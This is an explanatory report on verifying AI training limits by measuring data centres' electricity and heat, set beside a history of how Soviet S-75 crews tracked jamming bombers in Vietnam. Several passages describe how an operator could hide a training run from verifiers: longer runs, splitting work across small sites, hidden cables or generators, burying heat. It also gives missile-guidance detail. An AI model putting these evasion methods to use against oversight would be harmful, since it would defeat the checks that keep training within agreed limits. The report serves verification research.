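# Passive detection of frontier AI training from power draw and heat, compared with S-75 jammer tracking

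## What a verifier wants to detect, and what counts as passive detection

Passive detection of AI training means judging, from the electricity a data centre draws and the heat it gives off, whether it is being used to train a large AI model. A law or treaty to limit or supervise such training would need a verifier, an outside party that checks compliance and may have good reason to distrust the operator, the party that runs the data centre. Electricity and heat are attractive as evidence because all computing draws power and produces heat. Crews of the Soviet S-75 air defence missile system used the same approach earlier, when they could track an aircraft by the noise of its own radio jammer, without a radar echo.

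### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. To set the weights during training, chips process a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions, calculate which direction to adjust each weight, and exchange results so that they all start the next batch with the same weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes each iteration as a compute phase followed by a communication phase, repeated about once a second, with every step waiting for the slowest chip. A frontier training run repeats this cycle on tens of thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months, and produces one of the most capable models of its day.

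Developers train such models in two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the chips' time in this stage goes into generating answers, which is the same kind of work a finished model does for its users. This overlap will make it harder to classify workloads from outside.

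Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of material, such as a company's own documents. It works the same way as the original training but usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

Inference means running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests. The server first reads the whole prompt in a short, intense burst and then generates the answer piece by piece. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and drops finished ones at every step, so the work follows user demand and its mix keeps changing. Serving a popular model may take as many chips as training it did, so a verifier cannot tell training from inference by the size of a data centre or its electricity bill.

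### Why the rules count FLOP

A law or treaty needs a threshold for when a training run is big enough to matter, and most proposals set it by counting operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of the pretraining run as a sometimes adequate proxy for risk, but concede that agreements may later have to cover inference or later stages of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also recommends counting pretraining and leaving out fine-tuning, partly because a regulator would otherwise have to measure again after every adjustment to the model.

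Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that training commonly achieves around half of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.3 million chip-days, or 25,000 H100s running for three months. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,500 H100s for three months, or 25,000 for nine days. The same runs take fewer chips or less time on newer hardware.

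Both of these numbers have been used as legal thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California and New York now use 10^26 as their threshold for frontier models, and that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The Act treats models above its threshold as posing "systemic" risk. France and Germany have pushed to raise the European threshold, and MLex reported in August 2025 that the European Commission could do so by a delegated act, without reopening the law. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

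On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user backslashN adds that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, and thinks the news is really bad for agreements that rely on tracking compute.

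That may be too pessimistic. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models having used more, and guessed that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest, would need about 10^26 FLOP even with this year's better methods. But smaller runs are harder to detect with sensors. If the runs that matter shrink tenfold, the verifier has to notice a tenth of the chips, or the same chips running for a tenth of the time.

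### Two questions, and two ways to cheat

In Baker and colleagues' account of verification, organisations confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. A large cluster has thousands of high-end AI chips, and a large-scale use occupies thousands of those chips for several months. The verifier must check that the declared uses are genuine and follow the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Power and heat sensors help mainly with checking completeness, which Baker and colleagues divide into detecting undeclared large clusters and detecting undeclared large-scale work on declared clusters.

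Other papers make much the same division. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Scher and Thiergart put the two in sequence, with a verifier first locating the chips, then setting aside facilities that could not support a large run, and then checking the rest.

The two questions need different evidence. To find an undeclared site, the verifier looks for a large unexplained load or heat source, which could also be a factory, a power station or an ordinary data centre. At a declared site, the verifier already knows the address and perhaps the number of chips, and an honest operator serving customers would also produce a heavy load around the clock. Evidence that answers the first question ("there is a big data centre here") therefore does not help answer the second, which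 requires telling one kind of computation from another. An undeclared cluster in a back room of a known data centre falls between the two cases. Its power would show up in the building's total if it runs through the same meter.

Baker and colleagues argue that the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose whichever violation is less likely to be detected. An excellent meter at every declared site would therefore mostly push cheating towards hidden sites. A cheat could also split the violation between declared and hidden sites, keeping each part below the threshold.

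Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden sites, because the heat of so many chips is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the few factories that make them, and Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement. The sceptics seem to have the better case when a government is determined to hide its sites, because distributed training allows several smaller data centres to work as one. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of 5,000 chips that could jointly carry out a large run, and each of these would be much less conspicuous than a single giant facility.

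### Passive and active, remote and installed

Radar is an active sensor, which sends out a pulse and calculates the target's distance from the delay of the echo. A passive sensor sends out nothing and uses only what the target itself gives off. It therefore has no emissions that could warn the target, but it also can't measure distance by timing an echo.

Active methods exist for AI chips as well. In one scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its responses, which sets an upper bound on its distance from each server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. The scheme measures range much as radar does, but it needs a cooperative target.

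Wasil and colleagues use "passive" differently from radar engineers, which can mislead readers. They call energy monitoring passive when a state obtains grid data through espionage, and active when it uses devices to measure activity on the grid. A radar engineer would call both methods passive, since neither sends anything into the data centre.

Whether a sensor emits is also separate from whether the verifier needs permission to use it. A satellite that photographs a roof in infrared is passive and needs no consent from anyone at the site, which is why Wasil and colleagues list it among "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a state can use on its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite pictures to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities. A treaty can still help by binding the parties not to interfere with each other's observation.

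A power meter at a data centre's input cable is just as passive, but somebody has to let the verifier in to install it, and probably again to inspect it. The meter then provides a continuous record for as long as the agreement lasts, with many readings a second if it is good enough. Records from the electricity company fall between the two, because the measuring point may lie outside the fence but the verifier still depends on someone to hand over or steal the data.

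For undeclared sites, remote sensing is the only one of these options a verifier can use at first, because nobody can ask for access to a place they do not know about. An installed meter helps answer the second question.

### Why the verifier wants separate instruments

AI chips already contain counters that record power, utilisation and memory use in much more detail than a meter at the edge of the building could. The operator could pass these readings to a verifier, but it controls the machines that produce and transmit them. Kimpson and colleagues argue that on-chip logs, taps on the data network and interviews with staff all require trust in either the operator's staff or hardware the operator controls.

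Security features on the chip could in principle make such records hard to forge, but their history inspires little confidence. Baker and colleagues recall that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020. They also note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective technologies. Manufacturers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

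Self-reports have a similar weakness, though they are getting better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish such breakdowns regularly and an independent auditor to verify them. In their example, 19 per cent of compute serves customers and 64 per cent goes into research on new capabilities. Such a breakdown is very close to what a verifier wants to know. But an auditor who works only from the company's own records can miss whatever the company leaves out. An independent measurement gives the auditor something to compare the records with, and the rest of the regime has to deal with any mismatch.

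This is why there is interest in off-chip sensors, which the verifier controls and which are physically separate from the chips. Manufacturers can build them solely for security, and technicians can add them to existing data centres. But these sensors have to infer what happens inside a chip, and Baker and colleagues think that keeping the error bars small might take a sensor or network tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. Operators will also worry that the devices are spying on them. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose an open design that both sides inspect, no internet connection, and logs that inspectors read on site under supervision.

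The verifier also has to consider other possible power sources for the building, because even an accurate meter on the main cable misses power from a hidden second cable or an unmetered generator.

### Power, energy, overhead and heat

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured in watts, and energy is the total over time. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. A legal threshold in FLOP is also a total, but a single reading or satellite image gives at best a rate. To judge whether a training run crosses the threshold, the verifier has to follow the site for the length of the run or make assumptions about the time between observations. Even then, converting energy to operations gives only a rough estimate.

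Some of the electricity entering a site goes to pumps, fans, chillers, lighting and transformer losses instead of computers. Engineers usually express this facility overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that enters the site divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. If the equipment draws 100 megawatts and the PUE is 1.2, the main meter shows 120 megawatts. Over 90 days, the site uses about 259,000 megawatt-hours, of which about 43,000 are overhead.

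For their model, Kimpson and colleagues write this as

P_fac(t) = P_0 + P_AI(t),

where P_fac is the power of the whole facility at time t, P_0 a constant overhead and P_AI the part that varies with the AI work. The constant is a simplification. Chillers work harder on a hot afternoon, and also when the chips are busier, so some of the overhead moves with the weather and some with the computation. This is the price of a facility-level reading, one that covers the whole data centre. A few standard meters may be enough to take it, but every pump and processor behind them is something that the verifier must estimate and subtract before the number says anything about AI chips.

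Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. The chips do no mechanical work, and the signals that carry their results out of the building contain negligible energy. The electricity that runs the fans and pumps also becomes heat, through friction and warm air. A site that steadily draws 120 megawatts therefore has to get rid of very nearly 120 megawatts of heat, whether its chips are training a model or answering questions. The operator has some choice about where the heat goes. Wasil and colleagues mention underground data centres, and cooling systems that pump the heat into a large body of water.

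## How S-75 crews tracked aircraft by their jamming noise

The Soviet Union first fielded the S-75 in 1957 to defend major cities and other likely targets of American bombers. NATO called the system the SA-2 and its SNR-75 guidance radar "Fan Song". *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel* (Barker, 1994) describes its first success in a major air campaign, on 24 July 1965, when a missile exploded among four American F-4C fighters near Hanoi, destroying one and damaging the other three. From late 1966, American fighter-bombers carried jammers in pods under their wings, which masked the radar's echoes with radio noise. The noise hid an aircraft's distance, but missile crews could follow the direction the noise came from.

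### From a blip to a strip

*How does S-75 SAM's SNR-75/Fan Song radar works?* by the pseudonymous forum user Dilandu gives the most detailed description of the radar. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history by Nalty, gives the same outline. Two long, trough-shaped antennas sat on a rotating cabin. One swept a fan-shaped beam from side to side to measure azimuth, the compass direction. The other swept a beam up and down to measure elevation, the angle above the horizon. Both covered a sector of about 20 degrees, on different frequencies so the receivers could separate their echoes. A third antenna, a dish, sent commands to the missiles.

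Each beam consisted of short pulses, and the delay t of an echo gave the range:

R = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A delay of 200 microseconds means 30 kilometres. The operators had one display for azimuth and one for elevation, both of which plotted angle against range, so an aircraft appeared on each as a short blip. They turned the cabin until the blips lay in the middle and set "gates" around them, small windows in angle and range that followed the target.

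A noise jammer transmits continuously on the radar's frequencies, so the receiver picks up its noise whenever the beam points at the aircraft, no matter how long ago the last pulse went out. The noise therefore appears on the display at every range but only around one angle, and the operator sees a bright strip instead of a blip. The antenna receives best from the direction it points, so the middle of the strip still gives the aircraft's angle. The azimuth and elevation strips together define a line from the radar through the aircraft, but they don't give its distance along that line.

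The designers had expected jamming like this. Dilandu describes a semi-manual mode in which the radar tracked both angles automatically while an operator set the range by hand, because range was the easiest measurement for 1950s jammers to disrupt.

### Why the noise carries further than the echo

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens it in proportion to the square of the distance, so the echo falls as 1/R^4. The jammer's noise makes only the return trip and falls as 1/R^2. In full, the echo power S and the noise power J at the receiver are

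S = P G^2 λ^2 σ / ((4π)^3 R^4)

J = P_j G_j G λ^2 b / ((4π)^2 R^2).

Here P is the radar's transmitted power, G the gain of its antenna (how strongly it concentrates energy in one direction), λ the wavelength and σ the aircraft's effective reflecting area. P_j and G_j are the jammer's power and antenna gain, and b is the fraction of its noise that falls within the frequencies the receiver accepts. Dividing one by the other gives

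J/S = 4π P_j G_j b R^2 / (P G σ).

The jammer's advantage thus grows with the square of the aircraft's distance from the radar. When the aircraft is close enough, its echo becomes visible through the noise, which radar operators call burn-through. Nalty puts burn-through at 8 to 10 nautical miles (15 to 19 kilometres) for an aircraft with two pods in level flight.

Suppose burn-through happens at 16 kilometres. At 32 kilometres, the echo is 16 times weaker than at burn-through but the noise is only 4 times weaker, so the noise is 4 times stronger relative to the echo. At 160 kilometres, the echo is 10,000 times weaker and the noise 100 times weaker. The radar can't detect the echo at that distance, but it may still receive the noise easily.

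Colonel-General Anatoliy Khyupenen, who directed the Soviet air defence advisers in Hanoi, writes that crews could detect the jamming of B-52 bombers at 180 to 200 kilometres. Drenkowski and Grau translate his articles, which are based on his report on the bombing of December 1972, in *Patterns and Predictability*. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in the war, adds that bomber crews had to switch on and test all their jammers before they reached enemy airspace, which gave about half an hour's warning of a large raid.

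### Steering with and without range

The CIA's *Technical Data on a Soviet Surface-to-Air Missile Designated V-75* translates notes that a source copied from a Soviet document in early 1959. It lists two ways to direct the missile: a "three point" method, and "half rectification" (now better known as the half-lead method) for use when there is no interference.

In the three-point method, the radar, the missile and the target stay on one straight line. If θ_t is the target's angle and θ_m the missile's, the guidance computer simply tries to keep

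θ_m = θ_t

in both azimuth and elevation. The missile climbs along the line of sight until it meets whatever is on it, and no range appears in the equation.

The half-lead method aims ahead of a moving target:

θ_m = θ_t + ½ωT,

where ω is the rate at which the line to the target turns and T is the time left before the missile arrives. Without the factor of one half, the missile would aim at the point where the target is going to be. With it, the missile leads by half that angle and slides back onto the line as T runs down to zero. To calculate T, the computer needs the ranges of both missile and target and how fast the gap is closing. A jammed radar can't supply the target's range.

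Three-point steering makes the missile turn harder, because it has to keep up with a rotating line. For a B-52 crossing at 240 metres a second, 25 kilometres away, the line turns by about 0.0096 radians (half a degree) every second. At the average missile speed in the CIA notes, 850 metres a second, the missile needs a sideways acceleration of roughly 16 metres per second squared, or 1.7 times gravity, just before it arrives. With half lead it needs about half as much. The missile also loses speed on the curved path, and Dilandu says that the three-point method worked well only at fairly short distances.

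Nalty gives the warhead a lethal radius of 150 to 200 feet, or at most about 60 metres. At a range of 30 kilometres, 60 metres is a little over a tenth of a degree, so an operator following a broad strip of noise has to find its middle precisely.

Without the range, the crew also did not know when the target had come within reach. The missile could hit an aircraft about 31 kilometres away, but the noise of a B-52 was visible from six times as far. Arming the fuze also depended on range, because a command from the ground normally armed the warhead about 1,000 feet before the calculated meeting point. Another participant in Dilandu's thread writes that when the systems sent to Vietnam had no range, they had to arm the fuze 11 seconds after launch. Many missiles then went off in chaff, the clouds of metal strips that American aircraft dropped to confuse radar. Khyupenen also reports that chaff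 detonated some missiles early, but does not give the arming time as the reason.

### What the site still had to transmit

Crews could track the target passively, but they had to transmit to guide the missile. According to Dilandu, the dish continuously sent an identification signal to the missiles in flight, and a transponder on each missile replied. The two scanning antennas picked up the replies, the computer compared the missile's position with the target's, and the dish transmitted course corrections. Nalty says these commands had to begin within four seconds of launch, and American warning receivers could pick them up. Even when crews aimed through an optical sight, which the North Vietnamese introduced in 1968, the commands and the missile's replies went by radio.

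The missile guidance signal could be the only warning an aircraft got. On 9 April 1972, near Dong Ha in South Vietnam, an officer on a B-52 detected a guidance signal without any earlier signal from the Fan Song radar. At least three missiles came up, and one exploded about 50 feet from another bomber's left wing tip. The Americans concluded that the missile crew had tracked the bombers by their jamming.

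The Americans could also jam the radio link. Nalty reports that from December 1967 to the end of March 1968, missile crews fired nearly 500 missiles at F-105s hunting their radars and shot down only three. Two of the three had been jamming the tracking radar instead of the missile's transponder. Khyupenen says that in December 1972, jamming of the missile channels was rare and did not disrupt guidance. Both accounts may be right, since Nalty mentions that by then the North Vietnamese seemed to have missiles with a more powerful transponder.

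The clearest evidence that crews could stop the tracking radar from transmitting concerns the SA-75M "Dvina", the version in North Vietnam. Drenkowski and Grau translate an account in which some crews fired at B-52s without ever switching on the radar's high voltage during the engagement. Nalty describes a standby setting in which the Fan Song radar was ready to transmit at once but sent no power to its antennas. The 1959 notes on an early version of the system list three-point steering but no silent mode.

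*SNR-75M3 Fan Song E Engagement Radar* (Kopp, 2009) shows a later version of the radar with a television telescope that could follow a target's angles under jamming, which would let crews track it without transmitting. Late batteries often also had a second transmitter, the RD-75 ranging radar, which pointed wherever the main radar pointed and measured range when jamming kept the main radar from doing so.

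Crews had a strong reason to keep the tracking beam off, because American aircraft carried the Shrike, a missile that homed on radar emissions. According to Khyupenen, a Shrike could not lock on if the radar transmitted for no more than 15 to 20 seconds, and the one battalion that a Shrike put out of action in December 1972 had transmitted for 80 seconds. Nalty reports that experienced operators switched to passive tracking when they noticed an aircraft launch a Shrike, while a similar radar began transmitting from another direction to confuse the Standard ARM, a newer missile that could store the location of a signal's source.

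How well this protected the radars is uncertain. Drenkowski interviewed a returning prisoner of war who had counted more than 400 damaged radar vans in one park near Hanoi, many with pieces of American missiles in the wreckage. Some of that damage probably dated from earlier in 1972.

### The evidence from Vietnam

Nalty describes passive tracking as a regular North Vietnamese response to the jamming pods, though it involved "some sacrifice of accuracy". Crews followed the noise on the display and fired at its centre after checking the range. They got the range by comparing readings from widely spaced radar sites linked by radio or telephone, transmitting just long enough to fix the aircraft's position.

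An engagement over Laos in December 1969 gives a rough idea of the loss in accuracy. Missile crews fired at a group of B-52s and at two EB-66s that were jamming to protect them. The B-52s detected a Fan Song signal, so at least one missile crew had apparently used its radar for a few seconds to measure range. The EB-66s detected none. One missile passed within 50 feet of a B-52, while those aimed at the EB-66s came no closer than 5,000 feet, far outside the warhead's reach. This comparison covers only one evening, with different aircraft and different crews.

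By late 1972 crews had become better at combining the two methods. They had learned that B-52s usually attacked from about 35,000 feet and turned sharply after dropping their bombs. An operator took azimuth and elevation from the noise and calculated the range from the usual altitude h:

R = h / sin θ,

where θ is the elevation angle. At 35,000 feet (10.7 kilometres) and 20 degrees, this gives 31 kilometres. But if the bomber is really at 38,000 feet, it is almost 34 kilometres away, and the estimate is nearly 3 kilometres short. The operator therefore checked it by transmitting for a couple of seconds during the turn, when the banked aircraft directed the strongest part of its jamming away from the site. In this way a crew brought down the first B-52 that the Americans lost to a missile, on 22 November 1972.

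Operation Linebacker II, the B-52 campaign against Hanoi and Haiphong, began on 18 December and lasted eleven nights. The bombers flew in groups of three whose jamming overlapped. On the first night missiles brought down three bombers, all during the turn after bomb release. They brought down none on the second night and six on the third. These losses came largely when the jamming was weakest, so they are better evidence of combined tracking than of following noise alone.

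Khyupenen largely agrees. In the method he rates highest, the crew switched the radar on for 5 to 7 seconds before launch to look at the targets, the jamming and the chaff. They launched with the radar off, then switched it on again 15 to 18 seconds before the expected impact in case an echo had become visible. He credits this method with shooting down three B-52s in seven attempts, but that is a very small sample and the kills are his own side's claims. He also criticises crews who left the radar off throughout for fear of Shrikes, because they could not then pick out a target through the jamming and change to manual guidance.

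The American and Soviet totals for the campaign are very far apart.

| | Nalty, from US records | Khyupenen, in Drenkowski and Grau |
|---|---|---|
| B-52s lost to missiles | 15 | 31 |
| Missiles fired | 882 | 244 at B-52s |
| Missiles per B-52 lost | 59 | 7.9 |

Depending on which figures are right, the missiles were either quite effective against jamming aircraft or close to useless. Drenkowski and Grau doubt both sides' figures. They suspect that the US Air Force left out bombers that landed but never flew again, and they put the real loss at 22 to 27. They trust the Soviet missile count more than the American one, because the Soviet Union had to replace every missile fired. The American count could be too high because several crews could report the same launch, and electronic listeners could mistake an aborted launch sequence for a real one. About 250 missiles and 15 to 27 bombers would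 mean between 9 and 17 missiles for each B-52 lost.

*Countdown to Linebacker II*, a memoir by Pope, a technician who maintained B-52 jammers, reprints a 1973 newspaper summary of an *Aviation Week* article. According to the article, the defenders triangulated the sources of the jamming, calculated the bombers' flight paths and fired salvos of up to 100 missiles along them. Salvos that large are hard to reconcile with Khyupenen's count of 135 engagements with B-52s, 99 of them with two missiles and none with more than three. They also fit poorly with the American count, which never exceeded 221 missiles in a night. The triangulation is more believable, because Nalty confirms that the North Vietnamese used it.

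### When the noise misled the crew

An aircraft that isn't jamming leaves no strip to follow. F-111 bombers came in low with their jammers off and switched them on only after detecting a missile launch. F-105s searching for radars also kept theirs off, since the noise interfered with the Shrike's homing. Without jamming to hide the aircraft's echo, an S-75 crew willing to risk transmitting could return to ordinary radar tracking, but a crew with only a passive receiver would not have had that option.

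Several jammers close together created a different problem. Pilots learned to fly in loose groups of four, which an American laboratory director described as "a large, spatially dispersed source of noise". A typical formation was about a kilometre across, or roughly two degrees wide when seen from 30 kilometres, and the strips of the four aircraft could merge into one broad band. A missile aimed at the middle of that band might miss all four by hundreds of metres. If the pilots flew too close together, however, they became one compact source that was easy to follow. In November 1967 missiles shot down eight aircraft within four days. American investigators found that pilots had been bunching up to keep their bombs close together, and that some radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the range that the pods were jamming.

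A jammer could also be far from the aircraft it protected. The EB-66, a converted light bomber with up to 23 jamming devices, usually circled outside the missiles' range while the strike aircraft flew on to the target. A crew that followed its noise got an accurate bearing on the EB-66 rather than the strike aircraft. The jamming worked well only if the EB-66, the strike aircraft and the radar were roughly in line. North Vietnamese fighters and missiles gradually pushed the EB-66s back until their noise was too weak to hide aircraft around Hanoi. When an EB-66 came within missile range, its noise made it a target. On 2 April 1972 a battery just south of the demilitarised zone fired three missiles, probably at the source of the jamming, and one destroyed an EB-66C.

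### Recovering position with several receivers

A single passive receiver gives only a line toward the target, but a second receiver some distance away gives another line, and the target is where the two cross. If the stations are 20 kilometres apart and the aircraft is 40 kilometres straight out from one of them, an error of 0.2 degrees in the other station's bearing moves the crossing by about 350 metres. At 100 kilometres, the same error moves it by 1.8 kilometres. This is accurate enough to decide when to fire, but hardly accurate enough to hit the aircraft.

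When several aircraft are jamming, some of the points where the stations' bearing lines cross are false. Two stations that each measure bearings to three aircraft get nine crossings, only three of which are real. Bearings from a third station rule out most of the false ones, because three lines seldom meet at a point where there is no aircraft.

Czechoslovak engineers developed a more precise technique for finding aircraft by the signals of their own radars and transponders. Their systems, from Kopáč in the 1960s to Ramona and later Tamara, compared the times at which a signal reached several separated receivers. If it arrives at two of them Δt apart, then

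d_1 − d_2 = cΔt,

where d_1 and d_2 are the distances from the aircraft to each receiver. All the points that satisfy this equation lie on a hyperbola. A third receiver adds a second hyperbola and fixes the position on a map, and a fourth adds altitude. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the difference in distance by only 30 metres.

Pulses suit this technique because they have sharp edges to time. For a jammer's continuous noise, each station has to record the signal against a common clock, and a computer shifts one recording along another until the random fluctuations match. The match also shows which noise came from which aircraft, since no two jammers produce the same fluctuations. This takes precise clocks and fast data links, but the crews around Hanoi had only radio and telephone.

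### Five conditions for passive tracking

An observer can track a target passively only if all of these hold:

1. The target emits while it is doing the thing of interest. A bomber that jams all the way to its release point does so, and one that approaches in silence does not.
2. The emission stands out from the background at the distance where the observer has to work.
3. The observer can tell it from other sources, such as an escort's jammer or three more aircraft in the same beam.
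4. It gives the quantity that the next step needs. Two angles were enough for three-point steering, but the crew needed range to know when to fire.
5. The target cannot cheaply stop or alter the emission. For a B-52 over Hanoi, switching off the jammers meant giving the radar a clear echo.

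## How much computation a power reading reveals

Legal thresholds are set in operations, but a power meter measures joules, so a verifier lacks the operation count much as a jammed S-75 crew lacked the range. The verifier can relate the two only by assuming how many operations the chips perform per joule. It is fairly easy to convert a threshold into watts, which gives the size of the signal to look for, but much harder to convert watts back into operations, especially when the operator can choose how efficiently the chips run.

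### From operations to watts

Suppose a training run needs C operations, and each chip achieves F operations a second while drawing p watts, including its share of servers, network and cooling. The chips then achieve F/p operations per joule, so the run uses

E = C / (F/p)

joules. If it lasts D seconds, its average power is

P = E / D.

As an example, we use a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips over 90 days. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the H100's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and its power draw at up to about 1.5 kW with overhead. We assume that each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak, and draws 1.4 kW.

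1. Dividing 4 × 10^14 by 1,400 gives about 2.86 × 10^11 operations per joule.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that gives 3.5 × 10^14 joules, or 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
3. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so the average power is 45 megawatts.

Counting chips leads to the same answer: the run takes about 32,000 H100s, and 32,000 times 1.4 kW is 45 MW.

The figure of 1.4 kW per chip fits measurements reasonably well. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published records from larger clusters. Even demanding training drew on average no more than 76 per cent of the server's rated 10.2 kW, or 0.97 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and power conversion, which brings the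 total to between 1.3 and 1.55 kW per chip.

Reports on actual training runs give similar totals. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model trained with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates that its 4,096 processor modules used 5 GWh over 90 days. Scaled up to 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, this is 34 MW for the modules alone, or about 47 MW with Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling. But the 5 GWh is calculated from an assumed draw of 560 W per module. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) multiplies chip-hours by the same 560 W for the successor model, so neither report provides an independent check on the power.

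The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026 is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. That is 62 GWh per 10^26 FLOP, which would average 29 MW over 90 days. This is lower than 45 MW mainly because Epoch AI's estimates imply that each chip achieved about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second. Epoch AI based its FLOP and chip-hour estimates largely on vague public statements by xAI.

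Spreading a training run over more time lowers its power draw but not the energy it needs. In the worked example, the run draws 135 MW if it has to finish in 30 days, 22.5 MW over 180 days and 11 MW over a year. The year-long run needs fewer than 8,000 chips. An operator can therefore reduce the signal by training for longer, but this delays the result, and a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this trend may end around 2027.

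### The same run on current chips

NVIDIA's newer GB300 draws more power than the H100 but performs many more operations per joule. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts its power draw at 2.12 kW per chip, including the processor that manages it, the network cards and a share of the cooling. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists how many operations per second each chip achieved when 256 of them trained well-known models. The table applies the same conversion to three of these benchmarks, each for 10^26 FLOP over 90 days.

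| Chip, model and number format | FLOP/s per chip | Chips | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, worked example | 4.0 × 10^14 | 32,000 | 97 GWh | 45 MW |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 1.65 × 10^15 | 7,800 | 36 GWh | 16.5 MW |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 2.65 × 10^15 | 4,900 | 22 GWh | 10.3 MW |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, 4-bit | 3.58 × 10^15 | 3,600 | 16.5 GWh | 7.6 MW |

DeepSeek-V3 is a more realistic case for a frontier model than Llama. It is a mixture of experts, so each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. This saves computation, but the chips have to exchange more data and spend more of their time waiting for it. Llama uses all its weights for every piece of text, which keeps the chips busier.

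Benchmarks probably understate the power, since engineers tune them carefully and the results don't include weeks of breakdowns. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian-built model, is a useful contrast.

The main training run in *EngGPT2* lasted 23 days and averaged about 21 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak, reaching 31 per cent in its best stretches. GB300s running at 21 per cent of their 8-bit peak would need about 26 MW for the threshold run, if each still drew 2.12 kW. That estimate may be too high, because SemiAnalysis' 2.12 kW figure appears to start from the chip's rated maximum of 1,400 W, and chips in training usually draw less than their maximum.

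Better software also changes the conversion from power to computation. NVIDIA reports that software alone made DeepSeek-V3 training 1.5 times as fast on the same GB300 hardware within six months. If the chips' power draw stayed about the same, a verifier still using the old conversion would underestimate the computation by a third.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, is entering full production. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives each chip a peak of 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second for 4-bit training, and NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 chips at 227 kW. If the chips achieve a quarter of their peak, about the same share as the GB300 in the 4-bit benchmark, 20 racks could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and would draw a little over 6 MW, including network and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each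 year. At that rate, the power needed to reach a fixed FLOP threshold in the same number of days falls by about half every two years, which makes the run harder to detect from its power draw.

### A threshold run beside the largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the computing equipment at the largest site, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these capacities partly from visible cooling equipment, and about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

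With 20 per cent added for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW. A threshold run at 45 MW would be 3.6 per cent of that, and one that matched the efficiency of GB300s training DeepSeek-V3 would be 1.3 per cent. Epoch AI also says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. At a site like New Carlisle, that range spans about 250 MW, enough for fifteen threshold runs on GB300s. The verifier could not detect one such run from the site's average power alone.

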